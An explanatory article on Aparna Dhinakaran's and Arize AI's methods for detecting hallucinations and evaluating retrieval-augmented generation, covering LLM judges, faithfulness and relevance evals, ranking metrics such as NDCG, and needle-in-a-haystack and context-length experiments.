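# Aparna Dhinakaran on hallucination detection and evaluating retrieval-augmented generation

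## What does Dhinakaran mean by a hallucination, and why treat it as a production defect?

Aparna Dhinakaran is a co-founder and the chief product officer of Arize AI, which makes software for tracing and testing applications that run on language models. Before Arize, she helped build Michelangelo, Uber's machine-learning platform, according to AI Engineer's conference profile *Aparna Dhinakaran*. Arize gives away Phoenix as open-source software and sells a managed service called Arize AX. In August 2026 Dynatrace, a Boston company that makes software for monitoring computer systems, agreed to buy Arize for $915 million, as Whiting reported in *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition* (2026). The purchase was complete by 2 October, according to Daws (2026) in *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*. Dhinakaran advises companies to test and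 trace their AI systems more closely, and Arize profits when they take that advice.

### How a RAG system answers a question

Dhinakaran and Arize use "hallucination" more narrowly than people do in everyday talk about AI, where it means any confident false statement. Their use makes sense only in the context of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document store for text related to a question and gives that text to a language model, which writes the answer.

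A shop might have a help assistant on its website. Before customers use it, the shop's engineers split its help pages into chunks, which are passages short enough to search and retrieve on their own. An embedding model turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a customer asks how long she has to return a laptop, the embedding model turns her question into numbers too, and the retriever picks the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's. The software puts those chunks and the question into a single prompt, and everything in that prompt is called the context. The language model generates a reply from it.

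In a 2024 podcast interview, MLOps Community's *LLM Evaluation with Arize AI's Aparna Dhinakaran*, Dhinakaran described much the same sequence and counted "five or six different steps" behind what looks to the customer like one exchange. She said companies use these steps because the models were not trained on each company's private documents.

Any of the steps can go wrong. Suppose the retriever brings back the general returns page, which gives 30 days from delivery, but misses the page on electronics. The model then has to answer a question about laptops without any text about them. Its answer may state that the information is missing, or it may give a plausible but unsupported number of days.

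### Evals, judges, precision and recall

An eval is a repeatable test that gives a label or score to one aspect of a system's output. Ordinary software tests compare an output with the one right value, which does not work for free text because a correct answer can take many forms. Dhinakaran recalled in the podcast that some early teams borrowed ROUGE and BLEU, older scores that count the words an output shares with a reference text. She prefers an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to label another model's output. She argued that AI grading AI is not a big step from teachers grading students or interviewers grading candidates. An LLM judge lets a team label an answer immediately, without waiting for a person to establish the right one.

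In Arize's older prompt, the judge receives the question, the reference text and the answer, and must label the answer "factual" or "hallucinated". In an example from Arize AI's *Module @arizeai/phoenix-evals*, the question is whether Phoenix is open source. The reference text states that it is, the answer is that it isn't, and the judge returns "hallucinated".

Dhinakaran wants labels of this kind rather than scores out of ten. Her team had asked models to rate documents by the share of misspelled words, and a document with errors in 11% of its words got a ten, the score meant for a document with every word misspelled. The models in that test are nearly three years old, and counting misspellings is a different task from checking a claim against a text. Still, yes-or-no labels have the advantage that a person can check them, whatever the model.

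Two numbers describe how well a judge does. Suppose the shop's assistant gives 1,000 answers in a week and 50 contain a hallucination. The judge flags 40 answers, and 30 of those flags are right. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Its recall, the share of real cases that it flags, is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Twenty bad answers have slipped through. The shop, meanwhile, sees a count of 40 where the truth is 50, because

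$$\text{flagged} = \text{true cases} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} = 50 \times \frac{0.60}{0.75} = 40.$$

Changing the judge can therefore change the reported rate substantially, even when the assistant stays the same. In benchmark figures that Arize AI published for an early version of its hallucination eval, Google's PaLM 2 had perfect precision and 0.44 recall, while Anthropic's Claude 2 had 0.80 precision and 0.95 recall. For every 100 real hallucinations in that test, PaLM 2 would have flagged 44 responses and Claude 2 about 119. Both models are obsolete, and newer detectors need their own figures, but the same calculation applies to them.

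### Supported by the text, or true?

According to the same early documentation, which includes a prompt dated October 2023, Arize built the test for answers drawn from private or retrieved data. It warned users not to apply the test to facts the model had learned in training, such as Michael Jordan's birthday. In this sense, a hallucination is a claim in an answer that the supplied context contradicts or does not support, whether or not the claim is true.

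An eval that checks answers only against the retrieved text can pass a wrong answer. Suppose the shop cut its return window for electronics to 14 days last month but left up the old page, which says 30. The retriever fetches the old page, and the assistant wrongly tells the customer 30 days. The judge passes the answer because the claim is in the retrieved text, which is all the eval was designed to check.

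If the shop really does allow 90 days for electronics, but the retriever found only the general page, the judge should flag an answer of 90 days even though it is true. The shop has good reason to want the flag, because an assistant that says 90 days without support from the retrieved text could just as easily say it if the window were 14. The drawback is that a strict judge may fail a whole answer over a harmless addition, such as a mention that a laptop has a lithium battery, which every customer knows.

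The old label "factual" blurred the distinction between the facts and the retrieved text, since the judge had access only to the text. Dhinakaran blurred it too when she said in the podcast that the check was whether the answer rests on "something factual", then immediately explained that she meant the material from the retrieval step.

### The 2026 change of name

Arize has since clarified its vocabulary, but in doing so it gave an old name a new meaning. *Evaluators*, a guide to Phoenix's ready-made tests, lists the old hallucination test as deprecated (still usable, but being phased out) and recommends a faithfulness test instead. An April copy of the guide, *Evaluators* (2026), also includes the warning "Use for exploration only. Validate before production."

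Arize AI's faithfulness eval is its 2023 hallucination eval under a better name. It takes the question, the answer and one block of context, and returns "faithful" or "unfaithful". In its current documentation, *Faithfulness*, the company still says the eval is not for testing general world knowledge.

Phoenix now uses "hallucination" more broadly. Arize AI's *Hallucination* describes a test that checks an assistant's latest reply against the whole conversation, including the user's messages, any retrieved text, and the results of tools (outside programs the assistant can call). In its example, which is similar to the shop's, a customer asks about the refund window, a policy-lookup tool returns 30 days from delivery, and the assistant passes that on. The customer then asks about electronics, and the assistant replies that she has 90 days. Nothing in the conversation supports 90 days, so the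 correct label is "hallucinated".

Arize's new hallucination test does not count the assistant's own earlier replies as evidence, so repeating an invented figure does not support it. The test also allows general knowledge that does not contradict the record, and requires support only for facts specific to the situation. The remark about the lithium battery could therefore fail the faithfulness eval and pass the new test. An answer based on the out-of-date returns page still passes both, because both treat the supplied text as true.

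Anyone comparing hallucination rates across the change should check which test produced them and whether a hallucination scores 0 or 1. A hallucinated answer scored 0 in the older code example but scores 1 in the new test.

### The case for counting

A wrong answer about a refund is bad for a shop, but it takes more argument to show that it is a defect in the engineering sense, meaning a failure that a team can trace to a step and whose rate it can measure and reduce in a running system. "Defect" is an interpretation of Dhinakaran's position. Her clearest remarks on hallucination date from early 2024. Her talks and articles from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern agents, which are systems where a language model chooses and calls tools over many steps, and they apply the same reasoning to failures of every kind.

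The recent material is mainly about why testing before release falls short. In September 2026, Dhinakaran told an interviewer that evaluation had moved beyond right and wrong to "actually measuring the quality of the responses" (Weston, 2026, *Observability shifts as AI agents reshape operations*). In an August 2026 article with Prukalpa Sankar (listed in Arize AI's *Aparna Dhinakaran*), she argued that public benchmarks show how a model performs in general, while reliability in production depends on the context and software around it, which only the team that runs the system can evaluate. In her conference talk *The Future of Evals* (Dhinakaran, 2026), she said that judges with a fixed set of criteria remain useful but cannot catch every new kind of failure. She proposed adding agents that read through traces, the step-by-step records of what a system did.

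In a talk, Dhinakaran (2025) described a team that swaps prompts in a spreadsheet, compares a few outputs and ships the version that feels better, while the model and the tools may also be changing. Nobody can then tell which change helped, or on which questions. Unless such a team counts its hallucinations, it can't know whether it has fixed the problem.

Dhinakaran addresses hallucination more directly in the 2024 interviews. In Cerebral Valley's *Arize is expanding the field of AI observability* (2024), she cited a talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and took from it that language models are "actually meant to hallucinate to a degree". She added that models in RAG systems often give answers that were not in the retrieved documents, so teams have to measure how much the models hallucinate, much as earlier machine-learning teams measured a classifier's errors. In the podcast, she explained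 that when a final answer fails, an engineer steps back through the trace to the retrieval step and uses the other evals to check each document there for relevance.

How a team handles a flagged answer depends on the stakes. Some of the builders Dhinakaran described withhold any answer that fails, and accept a slower assistant because the judge has to finish before the customer sees anything. Others, with less at risk, show the answer and study the failures afterwards. One company worried that it would be liable if its assistant told a customer that a policy covered something it did not.

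This is believable as testimony from someone who had watched many companies try. Stronger evidence that counting hallucinations reduces them would be the rate in a single system before and after counting began, measured by the same judge.

The further step of tracking a standing hallucination rate beside the usual measures of software health comes from company material, not from these talks and interviews. Dynatrace lists hallucination checks with latency, errors and cost as signals for a team to read together. Arize AI notes on an unsigned page that a model can make up for missing context or retry around a failing component and still produce an acceptable answer, so a count of bad answers misses some faults. Braintrust, a competitor, states the whole position most bluntly. In *Hallucination*, it says the goal is measurement because eliminating hallucinations remains an open research problem,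 and it notes that rates can shift when users ask different things or a team swaps models.

Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, reported a survey in which 62% of IT professionals used AI agents to diagnose outages and 56% could not measure the quality of the agents' output.

### The objection from training incentives

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) instead argue that models produce confident falsehoods because of how developers train and grade them, well before any business deploys them. They add that more hallucination evals may not be enough to change this.

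Their argument has a part for each stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of telling valid statements from errors. They turn the model into a yes-or-no checker, which accepts any statement whose probability under the model is high enough, and test it on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. They then prove that

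$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{check}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where err is the rate at which the model generates errors, err_check is the rate at which the checker misclassifies, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For birthdays the middle term is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and δ is normally small after pretraining. What remains is that a model which cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones will write wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had set out an earlier lower bound of this type.

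Developers then refine the model, and could teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think the usual benchmarks discourage this. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess with probability *p* of being correct earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing never loses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way and give no credit for abstaining. Their remedy is to change the scoring of those benchmarks and to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question: a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *t*/(1 − *t*), and "I don't know" scores 0. An answer then pays on average only if

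$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, if } p > t.$$

At a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points.

Kalai and colleagues cite several studies which found that retrieval reduces hallucination, but their point about guessing still applies. A shop's return window for laptops is an arbitrary fact, like a birthday, so a model can get it only from the retrieved page. If the search misses that page, a model that learned to guess on tests is likely to guess here too.

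The two views conflict less than their emphasis suggests. Arize defines a hallucination as a claim that the supplied text does not support, while Kalai and colleagues define it as a plausible falsehood. Their doubts about extra hallucination evals concern the benchmarks developers use to rank models, not a shop's checks on its own assistant's answers. The shop cannot retrain the model, and if Kalai and colleagues are right about the cause, it has more reason to check, because the model comes with a tendency to guess that may change with the next model.

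They do correct one of Dhinakaran's claims, that a finished assistant is bound to hallucinate to some degree. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, and assistants hallucinate partly because their developers rewarded them for attempting an answer.

The same example shows why counting hallucinations alone is not enough. An assistant that sends every customer to the support desk makes no unsupported claims about returns, so it would pass a faithfulness eval every time. Counting correct answers as well would expose this problem. But if the shop scores "I can't find a policy for electronics" as a plain failure and adjusts its prompts to raise the score, it rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty, as do the evaluations that Kalai and colleagues blame for hallucinations.

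## How do her evals tell a retrieval failure from a generation failure?

When an answer fails, Dhinakaran advises stepping back through the trace to look at what the search returned. Arize's software does this with separate evals for the search and the answer. An Arize forum post, *Phoenix Metrics for RAG Evaluation Key Insights*, recommends a relevance eval on each chunk, a question-answering correctness eval, a hallucination eval and, where a team has human answers, a comparison with them. The eval prompts come from Arize's unsigned product documentation, not from articles under Dhinakaran's name.

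### What the judge sees and decides

The relevance eval tests only the search. The judge gets the customer's question and one chunk, but not the answer. Following the prompt in Arize AI's *Retrieval (RAG) Relevance*, it labels the chunk "relevant" if it contains information that can answer "the very specific question", and "unrelated" if it doesn't. A search that returns four chunks will usually include some irrelevant ones, so a single "unrelated" label isn't a concern. If all four are unrelated, either the search failed or the shop has no page on the subject.

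For the faithfulness eval, Arize AI has engineers join all the retrieved chunks into one context, and the judge checks the answer against it. If the label is "unfaithful", the model that wrote the answer is at least partly at fault, even if the search also did badly.

The question-answering correctness eval also takes the question, the answer and the retrieved text. In Arize AI's *Q&A on Retrieved Data*, the judge labels the answer "correct" or "incorrect" based on whether it fully and correctly answers the question using the retrieved text. The label covers the whole system, so an "incorrect" label alone doesn't show whether retrieval or generation failed. For example, if the retrieved chunks were irrelevant, the answer "I can't find a policy for laptops" would be faithful to them but still incorrect.

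Arize now marks its original relevance and question-answering prompts as legacy. Arize AI's *Document Relevance* still labels one document at a time but sets a slightly lower bar, requiring only that the document contain information that can help answer the question. In August, Arize AI's *Smarter PXI Workflows and Retrieval Evaluation* (2026) announced a newer test that gives one label to everything a retrieval step returns. According to Arize AI's *Retrieval Relevance*, the step passes if any meaningful part of the material helps. That suits agents, which may get their facts from a web search or a database, but one label cannot show which chunk was useful or where it ranked. Arize AI's *SDK Eval Metrics* lists only the whole-step version among its ready-made tests.

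The replacement for the correctness eval is less useful here. In Arize AI's *Correctness*, the judge receives the question and the answer but no documents, so it can't check an answer about a shop's return window against the returns page. Arize recommends the test for general knowledge. A team that wants the older diagnosis has to copy the old prompt into a custom test, and Arize's documentation includes the code.

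### Why similar text may not answer the question

Embedding search finds text that is close in meaning to the question, but that text may not answer it. If a customer asks how long she has to return a laptop, the search may find a chunk on how to pack a laptop for return, which covers nearly the same subject in similar words but doesn't say how many days she has. In Arize's example, the question is about the symptoms of COVID-19, and the judge should label a chunk on the history of coronaviruses and another on treatments "unrelated".

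Jason Lopatecki, another co-founder of Arize, called embedding search "very, very rough" in Zilliz's webinar *RAG Evals*. Embedding search compares distances between lists of numbers, while the judge reads the question and the chunk together to check one against the other. Arize AI's *Benchmarking Retrieval* treats the difference between similar and usable text as the core problem of retrieval. To address it, LlamaIndex's *RAG failure mode checklist* suggests adding keyword search, or fetching more chunks and using a reranker to discard the poor ones. A reranker is a second model that scores each chunk against the question and reorders the list.

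### Reading the three labels together

In the table, "relevant" means that at least one retrieved chunk passed the relevance eval.

| Chunks | Answer | Correct? | Likely fault | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Faithful | No | The search found nothing useful, and the model admitted it or repeated off-topic text | Check that the document exists, then improve the search |
| Irrelevant | Unfaithful | No | The search failed and the model guessed | Do the same, and instruct the model to admit missing information |
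| Relevant | Unfaithful | No | The model ignored the text or added to it | Change the prompt or the model, or send fewer chunks |
| Relevant | Faithful | No | The model answered only part of the question or a different one, or the text is wrong or incomplete | Compare the chunk with the full, current document, then revise the prompt |
| Irrelevant | Unfaithful | Yes | The model used what it learned in training, or guessed well | Supply the missing document, and do not count the answer as a success for the search |

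Arize AI's *Troubleshoot LLMs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Retrieval and Response Metrics* gives worked cases for two of these rows. It appears to be the guide that Amber R. (2024) announced to Arize's users in *Troubleshooting RAG*. In one case, the user asks for a prediction of future purchases and the model invents one. No document could answer that, so improving the search wouldn't help. The guide instead adds a line to the prompt telling the model to reply that the answer is unknown. In the other case, the first of four chunks was relevant, but the model still hallucinated. When the engineers sent only the first two chunks, the model answered correctly.

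The guide blurs the distinction in one place by listing faithfulness among the retrieval metrics and hallucination among the response metrics, although both compare the answer with the retrieved context. A team that took the first heading literally would try to fix its search when the fault was in generation. Arize AI's current tutorial, *Evaluating RAG Retrieval Quality and Correctness*, also emphasizes retrieval. It says a bad answer is usually a symptom of either a missing topic or a similar but unhelpful document, and doesn't mention a model misusing good text. That may well match what Arize sees among its customers, but a team should use its own labels to find the cause.

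Fiddler, which sells a competing product, also advises engineers to check whether the retrieved text gave the model enough information when an answer addresses the question but is unfaithful. The advice is sensible because an unfaithful answer can follow either good or bad chunks, and engineers can use the relevance labels to tell which.

The first row covers both an assistant that admits it cannot find the policy and one that recites the packing instructions, though only the first has responded correctly. Arize Phoenix's *Evals* describes a separate refusal test that could tell them apart. It records whether the assistant declined to answer, but not whether declining was right.

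The last row is hard to observe with these evals alone. If no chunk contains the answer, the judge can label a response "correct" only by using its own knowledge, which the prompt doesn't instruct it to do. A Phoenix tutorial from Mistral AI, a French model developer, notes that a model can answer correctly from bad context, but then checks the answers with an eval that relies on the same context.

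### Scoring an ordered list

Chunk labels become more useful when a team combines them into the scores that search engineers have long used. Suppose the shop's search returns four chunks for the laptop question, in this order: a warranty page, the electronics returns policy, the packing instructions, and an FAQ entry that repeats the policy. The judge labels the second and fourth relevant and the other two irrelevant.

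Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant chunk. Here that chunk is second, so the score is 1/2, or 0.5. The average over many questions is the mean reciprocal rank. Precision at *k* is the number of relevant chunks among the first *k*, divided by *k*. Two of the first four chunks here are relevant, so precision at 4 is 2/4, or 0.5.

Normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, takes account of every position. Dhinakaran has explained this measure under her own name: Eponymous Pickle (2023), a technology blog, linked to her article *Demystifying NDCG*, which she wrote with Amber Roberts, an engineer at Arize. Each relevant item earns a credit that shrinks the further down the list it appears. In the usual formula, which *NDCG (Normalized Discounted Cumulative Gain)* sets out, the item at position *i* has relevance rel_i, here 1 or 0, and the total is

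$$\text{DCG@}4 = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \frac{\text{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)} = \frac{1}{\log_2 3} + \frac{1}{\log_2 5} \approx 0.631 + 0.431 = 1.062.$$

The best possible order of these four chunks would put the two relevant ones first, for a total of 1 + 0.631 = 1.631. NDCG is the actual total divided by the ideal one:

$$\text{NDCG@}4 = \frac{1.062}{1.631} \approx 0.65.$$

If a reranker swaps the first two chunks, reciprocal rank rises to 1 and NDCG to about 0.88. Precision stays at 0.5 because the four chunks are the same. NDCG can also be high when the search is poor. In an example from Dhinakaran and Roberts, a list with one relevant item at the top and four irrelevant ones below it gets a perfect 1, which is higher than the score for a list with three relevant items in the lower places.

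Their article is about search pages and music recommendations, where people tend to look only at the first few results, but a language model receives all four chunks. Someone in the webinar's audience raised this difference and asked whether NDCG and reciprocal rank suit language models. Lopatecki replied that good retrieval scores and good answers tended to go together in Arize's data, and that the scores were most useful for catching basic faults. In one system, the reciprocal rank was close to zero for a batch of questions because the chunks were full of stray characters.

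Lopatecki described another fault that none of the three scores would detect. A company had separate web pages for different countries with the same English text, and the search filled the context with copies. If that text answers the question, every copy is relevant and all three scores are perfect, even though the model has received only one chunk's worth of information.

### Arize's sweep of retrieval settings

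An Arize article used these measures to compare search setups. It names Jolley and Siavichay as co-authors, but not Dhinakaran, and Lopatecki and a colleague presented the results in the webinar. The team cut Arize's product documentation into chunks of 100, 300, 500 or 1,000 tokens, a token being about four characters of English. They asked the system typical customer questions, retrieved 4, 6 or 10 chunks for each, and timed the replies. LLM judges labeled the chunks and the answers.

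The webinar compared plain embedding search with reranking, for a total of 24 combinations of settings. The article adds HyDE (hypothetical document embeddings), in which a language model writes an imaginary document that answers the question and the search looks for real chunks that resemble it. The imaginary document can get facts wrong and still use the right vocabulary.

Answers were best with chunks of 300 to 500 tokens. Smaller chunks can separate a fact from the details around it, and larger ones bring in unrelated text. Retrieving 10 chunks instead of 4 nearly doubled the waiting time with plain search and increased it far more with reranking. For fast replies, Jolley and Siavichay favour plain search with 4 chunks of 300 to 500 tokens. HyDE with reranking gave better answers than most other options but was very slow.

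Better search scores did not always come with better answers. Precision normally falls as a search returns more chunks, but it fell slowly enough to imply that the longer lists contained more relevant text, yet the answers got worse in almost every case. A team that measured only how much relevant text it retrieved would have chosen more chunks than was best for its answers. Reranking also scored slightly better than plain search on the retrieval measures in the webinar, but its answers were poor enough to surprise Jolley and Siavichay. They found that it sometimes moved the best chunk from first place to somewhere between second and fourth, and thought this might explain some of the missed answers.

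All of these results come from tests on one company's documentation, and the article does not give the number of questions. Lopatecki had also seen extra chunks do harm on customers' documents, but still wanted to confirm that the effect was real. The judges were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both long since replaced by newer models. A team today should rerun the sweep on its own documents, as Arize advises, before copying the settings.

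The scores also depend on which questions are included in the average. Arize's test set included questions that its documentation could not answer, and these lowered every retrieval measure. Jolley and Siavichay kept them in the main results because they considered this closer to real use, and put charts without them in an appendix. The software likewise saves two sets of results, one without the questions for which the search returned nothing relevant.

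Suppose the shop tests 100 questions and the search returns nothing relevant for 20 of them. If the mean reciprocal rank over the other 80 is 0.75, it is 0.60 over all 100. Suppose also that 12 of the 20 questions have no answer on the site, so the search was right to find nothing, but that it missed answers to the other 8. The fair score covers the 88 answerable questions and is about 0.68. The filter drops the 8 worst failures along with the 12 unanswerable questions because it checks whether the search returned anything relevant, not whether the documents contain an answer.

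### What the labels miss, and what reference answers add

To separate those 8 from those 12, somebody has to look beyond the retrieved chunks. Suppose the shop has a third page that answers the laptop question, but the search missed it. Reciprocal rank and precision do not change, because they use only the four chunks that came back. NDCG also stays at 0.65 if its ideal order uses only those four chunks, but it drops to about 0.50 if the ideal order includes the third page. Recall, the share of all the relevant chunks that the search returned, is two out of three. *Flavors of NDCG* (2024) therefore treats the version based on the returned list as a test of ordering alone and leaves recall for a separate measurement.

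Arize's tutorial offers a partial substitute, which is to plot the embeddings of customers' questions alongside those of the documents and look for clusters of questions with no document nearby. An engineer still has to check why each gap exists. The shop may never have written the page, or the page may be worded so differently from the customers' questions that the embedding model placed it elsewhere.

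The correctness label has a different weakness, because the judge checks the answer against the retrieved text. An answer taken from the shop's out-of-date returns page therefore passes both this eval and the faithfulness eval, and the page itself passes as relevant. The judge can also mislabel irrelevant chunks as relevant. In Arize's published benchmark, three in ten of the chunks that GPT-4 labelled relevant were not, and each such error can make a retrieval failure look like a generation failure.

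A reference answer, written or checked by someone who knows the current policy, gives the judge a standard that does not depend on the search. The judge can then detect the out-of-date page and recognize an answer that is correct but unsupported. A reference answer also allows a better test of retrieval. Databricks' *LLM judge reference* describes a "retrieval sufficiency" judge, which checks whether the context contains all the expected facts. If people have also marked which documents the search should return, a team can measure recall directly and, according to Databricks' *Step 5. Identify the root cause of quality issues*, use it in place of the judge's chunk labels. This work takes people's time, and someone has to revise the answers whenever the policy changes.

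Arize's tutorial saves some of this labour by having a model write ten questions from a single essay, telling it to ask only questions the essay answers. When the search finds nothing for one of them, the team knows the search missed something. But this kind of test set cannot show whether the assistant admits it doesn't know when it should.

RAGAS, an open-source library for evaluating RAG systems, divides the problem similarly. It scores the answer for faithfulness, and DataStax's *Evaluate RAG Performance* describes two of its retrieval scores: context precision, which measures how relevant the retrieved text is, and context recall, which measures whether the retriever found all the information the answer needs. Context recall can therefore detect missed documents, which Arize's chunk labels can't, but it normally needs a reference answer. The "RAG triad" in Snowflake's *Benchmarking LLM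 as a judge RAG triad metrics* doesn't need one. It checks the relevance of the context, the support for the answer, and whether the answer addresses the question, so like Arize's labels, it can't detect missed documents.

Relevance is also a weaker condition than sufficiency. If one chunk gives the 14-day window and another explains that the window starts on delivery, either could pass as relevant, but a customer who wants to know her last day needs both. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model judge whether the whole context contained enough to answer the question, without needing a reference answer, and then sorted other models' errors by that label. The larger models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did well when the context was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it was not. Smaller models often hallucinated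 or abstained even with sufficient context. If a shop using one of the larger models gets a wrong answer, that pattern would suggest a problem with the search and the instructions for abstaining. With a smaller model, the same wrong answer could come from the writing step even after a good search.

Arize's published benchmarks score the relevance and correctness evals separately, each against its own labelled dataset. They do not measure how often the combined labels identify the step that failed. An engineer could test that by deliberately breaking a working assistant, deleting the page that holds the answer for some questions and swapping in a weaker model for others, and counting how often the table identifies the correct fault.

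## How well do models use the right text once they have it?

Even when a search returns the right page, the model can overlook the sentence that matters or draw the wrong answer from it. In the diagnostic table, this is the case where the chunks are relevant but the answer is wrong. Dhinakaran and her colleague Evan Jolley ran two sets of experiments on this problem in 2024. In those experiments, "retrieval" means finding a fact inside the context. They put the facts in the context themselves, so neither study tests document search.

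### The needle in a haystack

Greg Kamradt, now of the ARC Prize Foundation, devised the original test in late 2023. He took essays by the investor Paul Graham and inserted one out-of-place sentence, the needle, which said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. He then asked a model to name the best thing to do in the city based only on the supplied text.

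Kamradt varied the length of the text and the depth of the needle within it. According to his slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, he tested GPT-4 at 15 depths and 15 lengths of up to 128,000 tokens, and Claude 2.1 at 35 depths and 35 lengths of up to 200,000 tokens. GPT-4 nearly always found the needle in shorter texts. Its accuracy began to fall above 64,000 tokens, mostly when the needle was in the first half but not right at the start. Claude 2.1 scored 27% overall.

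Anthropic reran the test and got 98%. Dhinakaran and Jolley (2024), in *The Needle In a Haystack Test*, credit both a needle that suited the essay's subject and an extra line in the prompt directing Claude to the most relevant sentence. Other accounts credit the line alone. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs*, Anthropic started Claude's reply with words announcing the most relevant sentence, which raised the score even for out-of-place needles. Willison (2023), in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, gives the same explanation. If they are right, Claude 2.1 could usually find the sentence even when it did not use it in its answer.

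Anthropic had trained the model not to answer when a document didn't support an answer well enough. In one of its examples, someone had inserted a sentence declaring a "National Needle Hunting Day" into a legal text, and Claude refused to recognize the holiday. The needle test scores that refusal as a miss, much as the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticize give no credit for abstaining. But a shop might want an assistant that hesitates to rely on a stray sentence. Before copying Anthropic's line, the shop should check that its assistant still says when the pages don't contain an answer.

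### Arize's version

Dhinakaran and Jolley replaced the sandwich with a random number that changed on every trial, so a stored answer from an earlier trial could not help. Their software searched each reply for the number, so a long-winded answer could still count as correct. With Arize's own evaluation library, a run took two hours instead of three days. They also tested separately whether the system recognized that it could not find an answer, but the results they discuss are all for questions with a needle.

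GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 failed in roughly the same places as before, in long contexts with the needle near the beginning. Adding Anthropic's line cut Claude's misses from 165 to 74, a 55% reduction, but did not reproduce Anthropic's 98% score. Dhinakaran and Jolley do not explain the shortfall. The needle here was a random number, which fits an essay no better than a sandwich recommendation does, so if a better-matched needle contributed to Anthropic's score, Claude did not have that advantage in this test.

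They also tested two models from Mistral AI, and the larger one, Mixtral, did far better than the smaller. They took this as a sign that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are better at finding facts. The evidence for that is weak, because they compared only one pair of models and the two also differ in size.

Searching a model's answer for an exact number avoids the errors of an LLM judge, but this doesn't work for a shop's free-text answers about returns, which can be correct in many different wordings.

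### Doing something with the fact

In the second study, models had to work with what they found. Dhinakaran described the study in *Tips for Getting the Generation Part Right in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, published in Towards Data Science. A longer version on Arize's site lists Jolley as co-author.

In the main task, date mapping, the context contained two random numbers at varying depths. The model had to add 1 to the last digit of the first number, convert the result to a month, and use the second number as the day. For example, 4827143 and 17 give April 17th, because 3 plus 1 is 4 and April is the fourth month. Each step is easy, but the model can't copy the answer because the date isn't in the context.

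Claude 2.1 at first succeeded almost four times as often as GPT-4, so GPT-4 was right at most slightly more than a quarter of the time. Dhinakaran and Jolley noticed that Claude's answers tended to include its working, while GPT-4's were short. When they told GPT-4 to "explain yourself then answer the question", it made no mistakes in the tests that followed. Claude also improved, but by less, and GPT-4 now did better than Claude.

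Dhinakaran suggests that explaining may reinforce the right answer in "embedding/attention space", meaning somewhere in the model's internal calculations. This is conjecture, because the experiments compared only the replies. A simpler possibility is that the model benefits from writing down its intermediate results. It generates a reply one token at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of its input. Once it has written that the month number is 4, it only has to convert 4 to April. The study did not test this explanation either.

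The other tasks were joining text, formatting and rounding sums of money, calculating percentage changes, and modulo arithmetic (finding the remainder after a division). Every model joined text well. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus formatted and rounded money almost flawlessly, but Claude 2.1 did worse. According to an unsigned summary from Arize, GPT-4 made small rounding errors in longer contexts, and modulo and percentage results varied with context length. The summary describes the models as generally doing well, whereas Dhinakaran concluded that they were "still not great at math".

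Claude 3 Opus did worse when it only had to report the numbers than when it also had to manipulate them, which makes little sense. The version with Jolley includes the warning that there "may be some mistake in our process", while the Towards Data Science version omits it. Both cite the drop as further confirmation that teams should test retrieval and generation, but a result that may come from a faulty experiment cannot confirm that.

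The date-mapping test supports the same advice better. Dhinakaran and Jolley had ranked GPT-4 first in needle-in-a-haystack retrieval, yet it failed most of the date questions until they changed the prompt. A good retrieval score does not guarantee a good answer. Because the result reversed when the prompt changed, a team choosing between two models should compare them with the prompts it will actually use, and try more than one for each model.

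None of this shows how often either model would misread a returns policy. A seven-digit number stands out in an essay, but the shop's electronics policy sits among the general policy, the packing instructions and perhaps last year's version, all of which mention returns and days.

### Text that competes with the answer

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which tested 18 models including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, came closer to those conditions. Chroma makes a database for embedding search, so it has a commercial interest in showing that developers should select text carefully instead of filling the context.

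Kamradt's question and needle share most of their words, so a model can succeed by matching words. Chroma wrote needles that answered the same question, some worded more like the question than others. Models did well with both kinds in short texts, but as the text grew, accuracy fell faster for the needles worded less like the question.

Chroma then added distractors, sentences on the same subject that do not answer the question. When the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave a professor's advice and another gave the classmate's worst advice. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Claude models tended to say they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

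In a more realistic test, Chroma asked 306 questions about long chat histories. Each model received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or an extract of about 300 tokens with only the relevant parts. All the models did better with the extract. Given one full history, Claude Sonnet 4 said it could not count the days between attending a gardening workshop and planting some tomatoes because the dates were missing. The history contained both dates.

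Chroma concluded that needle tests measure a narrow skill, and the original test can no longer separate good models from better ones. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked one model, Hunyuan-A13B, as it trained on long texts. Its needle score was nearly perfect after 20 billion tokens and stayed at 100% after 50 billion. The researchers call this "deceptive saturation" and recommend instead measuring how much probability the model gives to the right words.

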